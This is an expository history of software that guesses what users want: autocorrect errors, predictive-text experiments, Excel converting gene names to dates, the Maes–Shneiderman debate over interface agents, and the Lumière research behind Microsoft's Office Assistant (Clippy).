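Because the prior comes from counting words, a correction program is most likely to miscorrect rare words. Jurafsky and Martin give names as their example. Common names such as Smith are rarely affected. In a review article in *Contemporary Sociology*, a spellchecker changed the contributors' names Gareis, Beavais, Gerstel and Sarkisian to Agrees, Beavers, Gretel and Sardinian, according to Oxford University Press. *The New York Times* once printed the first name of the American football player DeMeco Ryans as Demerol, a painkiller.

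A user named Bill Vignola emailed Bill Gates to complain that Word automatically changed his surname to "Vaginal". Thorpe, who told Lewis-Kraus the story, also recalled that Goldman Sachs objected to appearing as "Goddamn Sachs". In response, Thorpe collected several hundred vulgar and anatomical words that Word should neither flag nor suggest. This prevented the most embarrassing replacements, but it would not have helped Gareis or Sarkisian, whose names became inoffensive words.

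A word's rarity is weak evidence of an error. *Spellcheckers* describes a study which found that when people use a rare word, it is more likely to be correct than a misspelling. A program can improve its guesses by learning the user's vocabulary, as DWIM did with its lists. A surname that is rare in the language, for example, may be among the words its owner types most often. This does not always work. One commenter on *iOS 18 and iOS 26 Autocorrect* (2025), a running blog post of complaints, reported that the iPhone still mistook the commenter's name for that of San Francisco's train system and sometimes inserted the train system's name automatically.

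### What typing experiments measured

The best-known failures of autocorrect are anecdotes that give little idea of how it performs overall. Users notice its errors but not its many successful corrections, as iPhone in Canada's *iPhone Autocorrect Creator Explains Why it Can ‘Ducking’ Suck at Times [VIDEO]* points out.

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports data from 37,370 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences on their own phone. People who used only autocorrect averaged 43.4 words per minute, compared with 34.8 for those who used no aid and 32.8 for those who used only word prediction, which offers words to tap. All three groups had similar uncorrected error rates, between 2.3 and 2.4 per cent.

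These figures do not show that autocorrect makes people faster, because the volunteers chose their own settings and quick typists may be more willing to leave autocorrect on. The researchers also had to infer autocorrect use from sudden changes in the text, so they would have counted someone who had it switched on but never triggered it as using no aid. The volunteers came from a typing-test website, and many were young women in the United States. In a subsample of 1,475 people chosen to resemble the US population, autocorrect users averaged 46.1 words per minute and people without aids averaged 42.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the autocorrect group was the fastest, which would be surprising if wrong corrections regularly wasted more time than good ones saved.

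Unlike autocorrect, word prediction only offers suggestions and leaves the decision to the user. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) reports a controlled experiment in which people copied text with suggestions always visible, never visible, or visible only when their probability passed a threshold. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked the keyboard, but they took longer on average because reading and judging suggestions takes time. Suggestions can therefore slow people down even when people are free to ignore them, and users' preferences don't reliably show whether suggestions save time.

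Experiments in which people copy set text cannot show whether suggestions affect what people choose to write. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each. Everyone used three versions of a phone keyboard: one that always showed three suggested words, one that never showed any, and one that showed them only when the system rated them fairly likely to be right.

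With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, compared with 14.6 without them. They contained about one fewer word that the system would not have predicted. For instance, a writer might settle for "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". The researchers think some people also skipped words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" would see "tennis" suggested, tap it, and leave out "green". This explanation came from an analysis they did after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the main finding.

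The suggestions had clear benefits too. Of the 124 captions with typing errors, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions. Most people typed faster with suggestions, although the gain shrank for quick typists, and participants strongly preferred having them. The difference from Quinn and Zhai's results on speed may come from the task, because a person copying a sentence already knows every word and has less use for suggestions. Arnold and colleagues had also trained their system on image captions, which made its predictions unusually apt and may have contributed to the difference. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, still describe the mental processes behind the use of suggestions as poorly understood.

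The writers had approved everything in their captions. Accepting "man" is not an error in the usual sense, and the person may be content with the result. Yet the software has influenced the intention it was meant to serve, and no measure of speed or accuracy would detect this. Longer suggestions seem to have more influence. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016), in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, found that suggested phrases affected content more than single words did.

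### Complaints about the iPhone keyboard in 2025 and 2026

Complaints continued after the move to language models. In late 2025 a video of an iPhone keyboard drew more than 10,000 comments. When the user pressed U, the keyboard highlighted U but entered H or J, so "thumbs up" became "thjmbs up". Several writers quoted in *iOS 18 and iOS 26 Autocorrect* could not reproduce the fault, but in February 2026 another writer, Filipe Esposito, reproduced it and filmed it in slow motion.

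Esposito argued that the fault probably lay in what the phone did after it registered the correct tap, so autocorrect may not have been to blame. In March, iOS 26.4 fixed a related bug in which keys seemed to respond to a quick tap but their letters never reached the text, leaving autocorrect to guess from an incomplete word. The noisy-channel rule assumes that the noise comes from the typist, but here some of it came from the phone. The blog's author installed the update and noticed no improvement.

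The complaints show how hard it is for a user to tell whether a wrong word came from a missed key, a lost tap or a bad correction. They are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post them, so they do not show how common the faults were. Some users turned off autocorrect, the part they could control. Oscar Garcia did so because it kept changing correctly spelled words into strings that looked like usernames. In an experiment on autocorrect failures, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that autocorrection directly affected how frustrated people were and how demanding they found typing.

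### Gene symbols that became dates

Spreadsheet programs also replace what people type. If someone enters "SEPT2" in Microsoft Excel, the program by default converts it to 2 September and displays "2-Sep". This saves effort for an office worker recording a deadline, but SEPT2 was also the official symbol of a human gene, and Excel changed it to a date when geneticists typed it.

After noticing that some gene names in their data had changed, Zeeberg and colleagues reported in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) that Excel could turn at least 30 gene names into dates. One was DEC1, a gene associated with cancer of the oesophagus. Excel could also read at least 2,000 laboratory identifiers as numbers in scientific notation, turning 2310009E13, for example, into 2.31E+19.

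The change destroys information. Excel stores a date as a count of days, so a cell in which someone typed SEPT2 in 2016 holds only the number 42615. Setting the column back to plain text afterwards produces that number, not the gene symbol. Two different genes, MARCH1 and MARC1, both became "1-Mar".

Gene name errors continued after researchers had reported the problem. In *Gene Name Errors Are Widespread in the Scientific Literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) used a program to search the supplementary spreadsheets of papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then checked the results by hand. They found converted names in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, or 19.6 per cent. In *Gene Name Errors: Lessons Not Learned*, Abeysooriya and colleagues (2021) searched a larger set of articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9 per cent. The newer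 program also recognised the five-digit numbers, so the higher figure does not mean that researchers had become more careless. But the errors had clearly not declined after the 2016 report.

Both surveys counted damaged files and did not measure how many false conclusions resulted. Many of the files were supplements to papers, and the authors may have done their analysis with intact gene names before exporting the list. In that case, the errors harm later researchers who reuse the file, and that harm is hard to count.

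The reader of a message usually knows roughly what the sender wanted to say, so a wrong word like "Cupertino" looks odd in its sentence, and the reader can ask about it. A gene list has no surrounding text to make an error stand out. About 30 of some 20,000 human genes have vulnerable symbols, so a random list of 500 genes would contain fewer than one on average, and a researcher could scroll through it without seeing anything strange. When software later compares the list with a database, it will often leave out an entry it cannot match, which makes the missing gene look the same as one that was never on the list.

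Excel also gives no warning when it converts a name, while the user could still undo the change. Word processors at least underline a word that is not in their list, but a date is a valid entry in a spreadsheet cell, so nothing marks it as an error. To check for converted names, Ziemann and colleagues suggested copying the gene column into a new sheet and sorting it, so that those names appear at the top as numbers. The test works well, but only a researcher who already suspects a problem is likely to run it.

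Excel's guess that an entry is a date is probably right for most users, since far more people enter dates than gene symbols. It is almost certainly wrong in a column that contains several hundred other gene symbols, but Excel applied one rule to everyone and ignored the rest of the column. The noisy-channel rule would account for those other symbols if the prior depended on the neighbouring cells, just as the neighbouring words determined the correction for "acress".

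Geneticists eventually changed the names. *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature* (2020), written by Bruford and colleagues for the committee that approves human gene symbols, announced new symbols for the genes that Excel converted to dates, including SEPTIN1 for SEPT1 and MARCHF1 for MARCH1. The Verge reported that 27 genes were renamed. The old symbols remain in older papers and datasets, and the new ones mainly solve the problem in English. Abeysooriya and colleagues noted that AGO2 can become a date in August when the software is set to a language in which the month is "agosto".

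In October 2023, nineteen years after Zeeberg's report, Microsoft added a setting to Excel for Windows and Mac that stops the program from converting combinations of letters and numbers to dates. Another setting makes Excel warn users before it converts data in a text file they are opening. Excel still converts to dates by default, so researchers have to know about the problem to turn the conversion off.

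## The debate between direct manipulation and interface agents

Excel applied one date rule to everyone, so geneticists had to correct the same wrong guess repeatedly. Software that learned from each user might have stopped making it after a few corrections. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, proposed interface agents that would learn this way and gradually take over tasks. Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, thought designers should give people controls good enough that no program had to guess. The two debated at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

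### FilmFinder and the case for visible controls

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe what successful systems of the time had in common. Under the principles in his 1997 paper, users act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps, point or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands, and see the effect of each action immediately. A wrong step does little harm because the user can see it and undo it.

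In 1993, FilmFinder applied the principles of direct manipulation to searching. It showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year along the bottom and popularity in video shops up the side. The user dragged a slider to remove films over a certain length or pressed a button to keep only dramas, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking on one brought up a description and the cast. Because the user set the filters directly, the program did not have to interpret a request put into words.

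In the debate, Shneiderman showed the same technique applied to the records of 4,700 young offenders, with each person's age plotted against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Odd yellow lines ran across the display. The researchers suspected a bug until they clicked on the lines and found drug arrests made in one county on one day and processed together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. The example makes a good case for direct manipulation when people are exploring data, but a weaker one when they have no time to look.

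Shneiderman also wanted users to be able to automate repetitive work by stating their intentions explicitly, for example by recording a series of steps as a macro and replaying it. Allen Cypher's program Eager tried to infer the steps instead. It monitored users' actions in Apple's HyperCard, and when it detected two similar sequences, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to do the rest. Cypher tested Eager with seven people, and Shneiderman called its success on two tasks encouraging but hard to generalise. A macro requires no guessing by the program, but users must notice the repetition themselves and know how to record it.

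### How Maes's agents learned by watching

Maes's best-known account of interface agents is a 1994 paper, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. In it, Maes objected that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and monitor every event. According to the passage preserved by Elon University, this would have to change if untrained people were to use computers effectively. Brandeis University's lecture notes on the paper, titled *Agents*, describe four of the agents, for electronic mail, meetings, news, and books or music. The mail agent learned to sort, forward, archive and delete messages, and the meeting agent helped to accept, reject and reschedule appointments.

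Programmers had already tried two other ways to give an agent the knowledge it needed. Users could write rules themselves, which took effort and some skill, or engineers could supply a large body of knowledge about the task, which took even more work and did not adapt to the individual. Maes thought an agent could largely program itself if the work was repetitive and if different people repeated different things. The agent would learn from the user's actions, approval, corrections, and explicit instructions, and from other users' agents when a situation was new to it.

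According to notes from Dalhousie University, the learning agent described each new situation by a set of features, each with a weight between 0 and 1, and compared it with situations in its memory. It then predicted an action and gave the prediction a confidence value.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A manager receives a personal message from a colleague, Ana, with "meeting" in the subject line. The sender has a weight of 0.5, the subject word 0.3, and the type of address, personal or mailing list, 0.2. The agent remembers three earlier messages:

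| Features that match the new message | Similarity | What the manager did |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, subject and address | 1.0 | Forwarded it to an assistant |
| Sender and subject | 0.8 | Forwarded it to an assistant |
| Subject and address | 0.5 | Archived it |

Forwarding accounts for 1.8 of the total similarity of 2.3, so the agent predicts it with a confidence of 78 per cent.

The agent then compared its confidence with two thresholds that the user had set. Below the "tell-me" threshold, it did nothing. Between that and the higher "do-it" threshold, it suggested the action. Above the do-it threshold, it carried out the action and added it to a list for the user to inspect. If the manager has set the thresholds at 50 and 90 per cent, the agent suggests forwarding Ana's message. After the manager forwards three more messages exactly like it, the agent's confidence reaches 91 per cent (4.8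 out of 5.3), and it forwards the next one itself.

This arrangement let users tolerate many poor suggestions while allowing very few unwanted actions. It also gave them some basis for judging how much to trust an agent, since they would normally see its suggestions for a while before it began to act alone.

But the 91 per cent measures how closely the remembered cases agree, not how likely the agent is to be right. If Ana writes about a meeting to plan the assistant's surprise party, every feature matches and the agent forwards the message to the assistant. People's habits also don't always reflect what they want. Maes (1995), in *Intelligent Software*, asked whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or try to teach them better ones, and who would decide what "better" meant.

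### Letizia, Firefly and Kasbah

By 1997 Maes's group had moved on to the web. Henry Lieberman built Letizia, which collected keywords from the pages a person visited and looked ahead through the links on the current page. It then suggested pages, and the user could dismiss a bad suggestion with a glance. Someone who had read a lot about scuba diving, for example, might learn that an entertainment site had pages on diving in Florida.

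Firefly, a commercial service that Maes co-founded, recommended films and music by comparing users' tastes. Maes explained this method, known as collaborative filtering, to the online magazine Edge, using a restaurant site as an example. Users say which restaurants they like. Without needing any information about the food, the software finds other users with similar tastes and recommends places they enjoyed.

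Kasbah's agents bought and sold second-hand goods. In Maes's example, the owner of a U2 album tells an agent to sell it within two months, ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and keep the price high until near the deadline. Kasbah acted the most independently of the three systems, but it had the least to infer because the seller had already stated the goal and its limits. Users can therefore delegate a task without leaving the software to infer what they want.

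### Overload, untrained users and the car nobody wants to repair

Maes argued that the graphical interface suited the computers of twenty years earlier, when everything on a machine was where its one user had put it. The web, she said, changed continuously, and nobody could draw a picture of it because it had no overall structure. Shneiderman proposed using the screen better by showing 4,000 or more items in an orderly display instead of 40 icons.

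Maes replied that they were studying different problems. Shneiderman's examples involved professional users and well-organised data, while hers involved people who used the web for a few hours a week. This difference explains much of the disagreement. FilmFinder worked because every film had a year, a length and a category, but web pages had no such common labels.

Maes and Shneiderman both used the video recorder as evidence. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) contains position statements for the second debate. In hers, Maes cited recorders that blinked 12 o'clock all over the world as a sign that untrained people needed to delegate. Shneiderman cited owners who doubted that they could set a recorder properly as a sign that people avoid complex, unpredictable machines. The recorder had neither a good interface nor an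 agent, so these examples do not show which of the two its owners needed.

Maes next argued that people delegate when they have too much to do, as professors do to students, and that there are some jobs they don't want at all. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. This is a convincing answer to the view that good controls always remove the need for help. However, a car owner can tell afterwards whether the engine runs. People who delegate their choice of news cannot easily tell which articles the agent left out, so they may never discover what they missed.

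### Predictability, human-like agents and responsibility

Shneiderman thought people would stop using software they could not predict. He pointed to pilots and nuclear-plant operators, who tend to switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do, even if it might help in an emergency.

Maes had already ruled out using agents in cockpits and medical systems. When an audience member asked about them, she said she worked on applications where an error "is not very costly", because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. A wrong web page did not matter much. This limit removes much of her conflict with Shneiderman, whose strongest examples came from settings where errors can kill people, though it is easy to miss beside her predictions of a social revolution.

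Shneiderman argued that presenting a computer as a person misleads designers, deceives users, and takes away users' sense of having done the job themselves. He listed failures such as chatty bank machines and Microsoft's Bob, which used cartoon helpers. He also quoted Maes's earlier prediction that agents would appear as living entities with animated faces, and joked that there were two Pattie Maeses.

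Maes answered that Shneiderman was quoting separate research on synthetic characters, and agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. But the prediction he quoted appears in *Intelligent Software*, which is about the same kind of software agent she was defending, so he was right that her position had changed. Microsoft's Office Assistant soon brought animated helpers to a far larger audience.

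Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. Programmers or operators cause computer failures, he said, and talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the machine. Maes agreed that people should answer for the agents they use, but did not see why agents differed from other software. But in a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, she had predicted disputes over who was responsible when, for example, an agent bought something its user did not want.

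Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the second debate, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took pictures with it, and almost all were out of focus. The camera had focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining this, partly Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps partly the manufacturer for giving no warning.

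Three parties therefore shared the blame even for a simple guess about what to focus on. Blame is harder to divide when an agent learns, because its behaviour also depends on the user's history, and the action that went wrong may be one that neither the programmer nor the user chose. Maes's reply about ordinary software does not address this difference.

### Where the two positions met

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptation. He was happy for software to adapt below the surface as long as users could still predict what it would do. A computer constantly rearranges where it stores data on a disk, for example, but the user saves a file and gets it back. He praised Firefly on these grounds, noting that people used it by clicking on choices and that its website never mentioned agents.

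Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted the parts of the display most likely to interest the user, who could follow the suggestion or ignore it.

The compromise works better for disk storage than for film recommendations. A computer returns the same file no matter where on the disk the file is stored. But when a recommender adapts, it changes the results, so users may be unable to predict what they will see even if they know exactly what each button does. Maes's highlighting reduces this problem because the other films stay on the screen. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research later developed a set of design principles for combining direct manipulation with interface agents.

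Neither side reported an experiment that compared an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task. Shneiderman ended by pleading for such evidence from studies that measured real users' performance as well as their satisfaction on realistic tasks. Experiments on adaptive menus later supplied some of it.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, raised an objection that a better interface would not have resolved. His 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* argued that people lower themselves to make an agent look smart. They defer to the program because its makers call it intelligent, and then restrict themselves to the categories it can handle. His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He thought its owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that happened to fit its database.

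He also predicted that an agent would have a cartoon version of its user's interests and show the user a cartoon version of the world, and that advertising would become the art of controlling agents. The prediction about advertising has held up well. Companies now put great effort into making their pages rank highly in search engines and recommendation feeds.

Lanier said he would not object if users could read and edit the agent's profile of them, but that the program would then no longer be an agent. One of Maes's design principles was to make the user model available to the user, so by that definition the two disagreed less than his tone implied.

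Maes accepted part of the criticism. In a forum post, *Re: re: Intelligent Software*, she agreed that agents could to some extent shut down thought, and compared them to calculators, which have left people worse at arithmetic. She told Edge that she would happily lose the skill of checking whether there was milk in the fridge, but that people who read only the news an agent selected could develop tunnel vision. Her group had therefore built a personalised newspaper in two versions. One showed only the articles the agent had picked, and the other, which she recommended, showed the whole paper with those articles highlighted.

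Highlighting keeps everything available, but it may still influence what people read, much as optional keyboard suggestions influenced what people wrote in the caption experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos. That result supports a modest version of Lanier's claim, though it does not show that anyone became a lesser person.

### What Maes and Shneiderman say now

The argument continued after 1997 with *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999), a panel with both Shneiderman and Lieberman at a conference about the web. Language models later revived the debate. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) proposed a workshop on combining the two approaches, arguing that better algorithms alone would not stop chatbots from producing unpredictable output.

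UIST, a conference on user-interface technology, scheduled a new keynote debate between Maes and Shneiderman for 4 November 2026 in Detroit. The organisers' announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), argues that neither side won in the 1990s. Direct manipulation remained the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, while Maes's agents became common under other names, such as recommender systems.

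Maes is still optimistic about agents but critical of the people building them. Rogers reports in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that Maes calls many engineers "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers and worries that users trust answers they should not.

In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) now accepts a typed request as a starting point, but proposes adding a control panel of buttons, menus and sliders that shows what else the user might specify. He notes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, which most people never request because they don't know the styles exist. His panel would display possible goals, tones and formats, and AI could set the defaults. If the panel also displayed what the software had inferred from the request, users could correct a misreading before it affected the answer.

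Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent" and prefers "supertool". Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, replied that calling AI just a tool understates what is at stake, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know. Shah suggested a competition to design a search interface that was measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

### How the predictions turned out

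Shneiderman's judgement of natural language was accurate for its time but failed as a forecast. He observed in 1997 that products such as Lotus HAL, which accepted typed English requests for spreadsheets, had disappeared. Language-model assistants have since made typed requests an everyday way of using a computer, and his own proposal now begins with a typed request.

Shneiderman's prediction about speech is harder to judge. He expected it to serve mainly disabled users and people whose hands or eyes were busy, partly because speaking a command occupies the short-term memory that people need for solving problems. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often failed to understand her accent. Spoken commands are now routine on phones and home speakers, which goes well beyond what he foresaw when even voice dialling had not caught on. But people often give them while driving or cooking,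 when their hands are busy, and office workers still mostly type and point.

Shneiderman also predicted that social interfaces would have no future. Animated faces remained rare, but chatbots brought back conversation with computers that write much like people.

Maes expected the browser to become "the one and only interface" within a year, but it did not. She had also written that direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation, but people still use direct manipulation whenever they swipe or drag. She was right that people would need software to choose among more material than they could inspect. She and Shneiderman both correctly expected collaborative filtering to matter.

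Shneiderman's complaint that agent researchers neglected supervision still has supporters. Passi (2026) argues in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current designs impede human oversight and that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. It is a position paper and does not measure the size of the effect.

Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) have made the kind of comparison Shneiderman asked for, on a small scale. For *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, they had 18 people, two-thirds of them professional data journalists, make interactive maps with visual controls, with written prompts, and with a tool that combined both. In the combined tool, OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each prompt into the same small edits that the buttons and sliders produced, so users could see the changes in the controls and undo them one at a time.

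When they had the choice, participants made only 6.14 per cent of their edits by prompt. They found it easier to recognise the right control than to describe the change they wanted, and they used prompts mainly for repetitive edits or when they could not work out how to do something manually. But all of them had to reproduce a fixed map, so they knew what they wanted and had to get each detail right. The experiment did not include a task like Maes's example of car repair, which people would rather hand over completely.

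## Microsoft's Office Assistant: from Lumière to Clippy

By the time Maes and Shneiderman debated in early 1997, Microsoft had built an interface agent, the Office Assistant, into Office 97, the software suite that included Word and Excel. The assistant answered typed questions, showed tips and sometimes offered help that users hadn't asked for. Users could choose among several cartoon characters, but the default was an animated paperclip that Microsoft named Clippit and almost everyone else called Clippy.

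The Assistant grew out of two earlier projects. Lumière, a research prototype, estimated what help people needed based on their actions. Microsoft Bob, a commercial product, used cartoon characters to make home computers seem friendlier.

### Microsoft Bob and the office guru

Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, recalls in his memoir, *Hardcore Software*, that Office had gained so many commands that customers wrote to Microsoft asking for features it already had. People who got stuck usually asked a colleague down the hall who had mastered the programs. Sinofsky's team called this colleague the guru and set out to build a software equivalent.

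Microsoft had addressed a similar problem for home users with Bob, launched in January 1995. Bob showed pictures of a house in place of the Windows desktop. The user clicked a chequebook to manage money or a pad of paper to write a letter, and a cartoon dog acted as a guide. The idea drew on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who found that people tend to react to computers much as they react to other people.

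Adults found Bob belittling, according to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a historian's account of the Assistant. They could not turn its characters off. Sinofsky told the online magazine Salon that one of the main lessons of Bob was that users needed a way out. Office 97 users could switch the Assistant off, although this took some effort, according to Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997).

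### Experts in the next room

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began Lumière in 1993. They first tested whether a skilled person could do the job they had in mind for the software (*The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998). Psychologists at Microsoft gave people of varying ability Excel tasks and told them that an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice on a second screen. The advice really came from Excel experts in a soundproofed room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks.

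The experts could identify users' goals by watching them, but they found it hard and were usually unsure what a user was trying to do and whether help would be worth giving. Bad advice distracted users. Although they knew the system was experimental, they read its suggestions carefully and often began trying features unrelated to their task. The hidden expert then took this as a sign of a correct guess and sent more of the same advice.

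That loop could mislead any program that learns from what its users do next, since people may follow a suggestion just because they trust it. With practice the experts became more cautious. They broke their advice into small steps and introduced it with "if you are trying to do x".

The studies also helped the researchers decide which clues to use. Someone who opened menu after menu, or clicked on parts of the screen that did nothing, was probably searching for a command. A sudden pause after steady work might mean the user was puzzling over a problem. An undo command, or a dialog box closed as soon as it opened, suggested the last step had gone wrong.

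### From clicks to an offer of help

Ordinary Excel did not send such clues to other programs, so the Excel team built a special version that did. It recorded visits to menus, dialog boxes opening and closing, and the cells or charts the user selected. The researchers wrote a small language to turn these records into descriptions of behaviour. For example, a designer could define a pause as a certain number of seconds without action, and then define a pause after scrolling.

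Lumière fed these descriptions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Inexperience or a difficult task made a user more likely to need help, and a user who needed help was more likely to pause or search through menus. Distraction could also cause a pause, so a pause alone was weak evidence of a need for help. As in the noisy-channel method of spelling correction, the program worked backwards from the evidence to its probable cause.

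In the researchers' example, a user searches through several menus, selects the entire spreadsheet and pauses, and a small window then offers help. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the program might use these actions as clues to determine whether to offer help. The calculation treats the clues as independent and starts with a 10 per cent chance that the user would welcome help.

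| Observation | Chance if help is welcome | Chance if it is not | Updated probability that help is welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches several menus | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Pauses | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% |

A user who would welcome help is six times as likely to search the menus as one who would not, so the search changes the odds from 1:9 to 6:9. The pause triples them to 18:9, or two to one.

Lumière estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems in Excel, and separately estimated whether the user wanted help. Selecting the whole spreadsheet mainly indicates what the user needs help with, and might make a formatting problem more likely than a chart problem.

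Old clues counted for less. For some of them, experts set how long they kept their full weight and how fast they then faded, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions. As a menu search fades, its two probabilities in the table move towards 0.4 and 0.9, the values for a user who has not searched. With a half-life of ten actions, both equal 0.5 after ten more actions, and the search no longer affects the estimate. A pause at that point would raise the probability only to 25 per cent.

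Lumière also took account of users' skill. They could state their own level, and the program recorded the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read. It could recognise about 600 terms in typed questions, and it combined this evidence with evidence from the user's actions.

The program offered help once the probability that the user wanted it passed an action threshold. At a threshold of 60 per cent, the user in the example gets an offer after the pause but not before it. Users set the threshold with a slider in the help window, which they could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". Horvitz calls the slider a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website.

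Even at 67 per cent, one offer in three would be unwanted, so the researchers tried to make offers easy to ignore. The window did not interrupt typing, and it disappeared after a brief apology if the user ignored it. Lumière then made no further offer until it calculated that a different topic was most likely. The group also experimented with weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each interruption, an approach Horvitz later expressed in formulas.

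### What Office 97 kept and what it left out

The researchers showed the Excel prototype to the Office division in January 1994 and then worked with it on a commercial version. One part, a system for interpreting typed questions, came out in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard. Horvitz and colleagues list how the Office 97 Assistant differed from the prototype:

| | Lumière on Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
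|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| User's skill | Stated level and stored profile | Not considered |
| User's actions | Patterns over time, with older evidence fading | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | Offered when the probability of need passed the user's threshold | Not controlled by the Bayesian model |

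In Office 97, people therefore received the model's guesses only when they asked for help. Sinofsky gives an example in *More about learning from the past*, a post on his Microsoft blog. If someone clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked the Assistant, it was meant to suggest help with printing.

A separate set of simple rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian model to determine when to interrupt. Salon's 1997 article, which draws on an interview with Horvitz, describes the periodic tips as essentially random.

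Sinofsky's memoir is vaguer about the division between the model and the rules. He describes a plan to offer suggestions "either proactively or on request" and blames the model for failing to judge when help would be welcome. The 1998 paper is the better guide to what shipped, because the people who built the model wrote it soon after the release and listed the omissions one by one. They also thanked the Office team warmly, so the paper does not read like an attempt to shift the blame.

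The character was the Office team's biggest gamble, according to Sinofsky. The team used it to deliver routine messages, such as a question about saving a file, as well as advice, so people who never wanted help still had to deal with it.

### "Dear" and the offer to help with a letter

When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant said that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. If they accepted, Word opened a complicated series of forms with many options, most of which went unused. Sinofsky calls this offer "the mistake". His team had thought it acceptable because Word already displayed a tip about its letter-writing feature in a yellow bar across the screen.

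The Lumière researchers had distinguished between a user's "goal", the task the user was working on, and a "need", information or automated help that would make the task easier. This distinction explains what went wrong. The word "Dear" is strong evidence that someone's goal is to write a letter, but hardly any evidence of a need, because the user has not searched the menus, paused or undone anything. If one letter writer in ten would like help, nine offers in ten are unwanted, even if Word recognises letters perfectly.

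### What Microsoft's tests missed

Sinofsky describes Microsoft's usability research on the Assistant, which began in early 1994, as the most intensive his group had done on any feature, with some tests repeated in Japan and Europe. He recalls more praise than most people would now believe. Technical users were more hostile. Some wanted to turn the character off at once, and others said it was not for them but might help someone else. *Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015) reports that women in Microsoft's focus groups complained that the character was leering at them.

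These accounts may describe different sessions, and Sinofsky gives no counts to show how common each reaction was. After the release, he told Salon that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that several corporations were upgrading because of the Assistant. He dismissed the insults in online newsgroups as unrepresentative. His doubt was reasonable, but companies choosing software are also a poor sample of the people who have to use it every day.

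Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, later estimated that about half of users liked the Assistant. In an essay quoted by Kennedy (2004), he wrote that this was not good enough, because a large part of the other half strongly disliked it. Kennedy, a lawyer who wrote about technology, liked it and said that its answers to typed questions were nearly always what he needed.

According to SIGCIS, Pratley also said that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. This may explain much of the gap between the tests and the later complaints. A volunteer in a usability laboratory might see the offer to help write a letter once and find it charming, while someone who wrote letters for a living could see it several times a day.

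Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, independently studied the complaints for his 2003 thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen agents. He found that people's reactions depended on how an agent looked and behaved, and on the label that they or the system gave it.

The interviews revealed two misunderstandings, according to a passage from the thesis quoted in *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009). Beginners, the people the Assistant was supposed to help most, were not sure what it was for. Fairly experienced users thought it was responsible for things that other parts of Word did, such as automatic formatting. Some of the hostility towards the paperclip may therefore have been annoyance with Word's other guesses, which had no visible character for users to blame.

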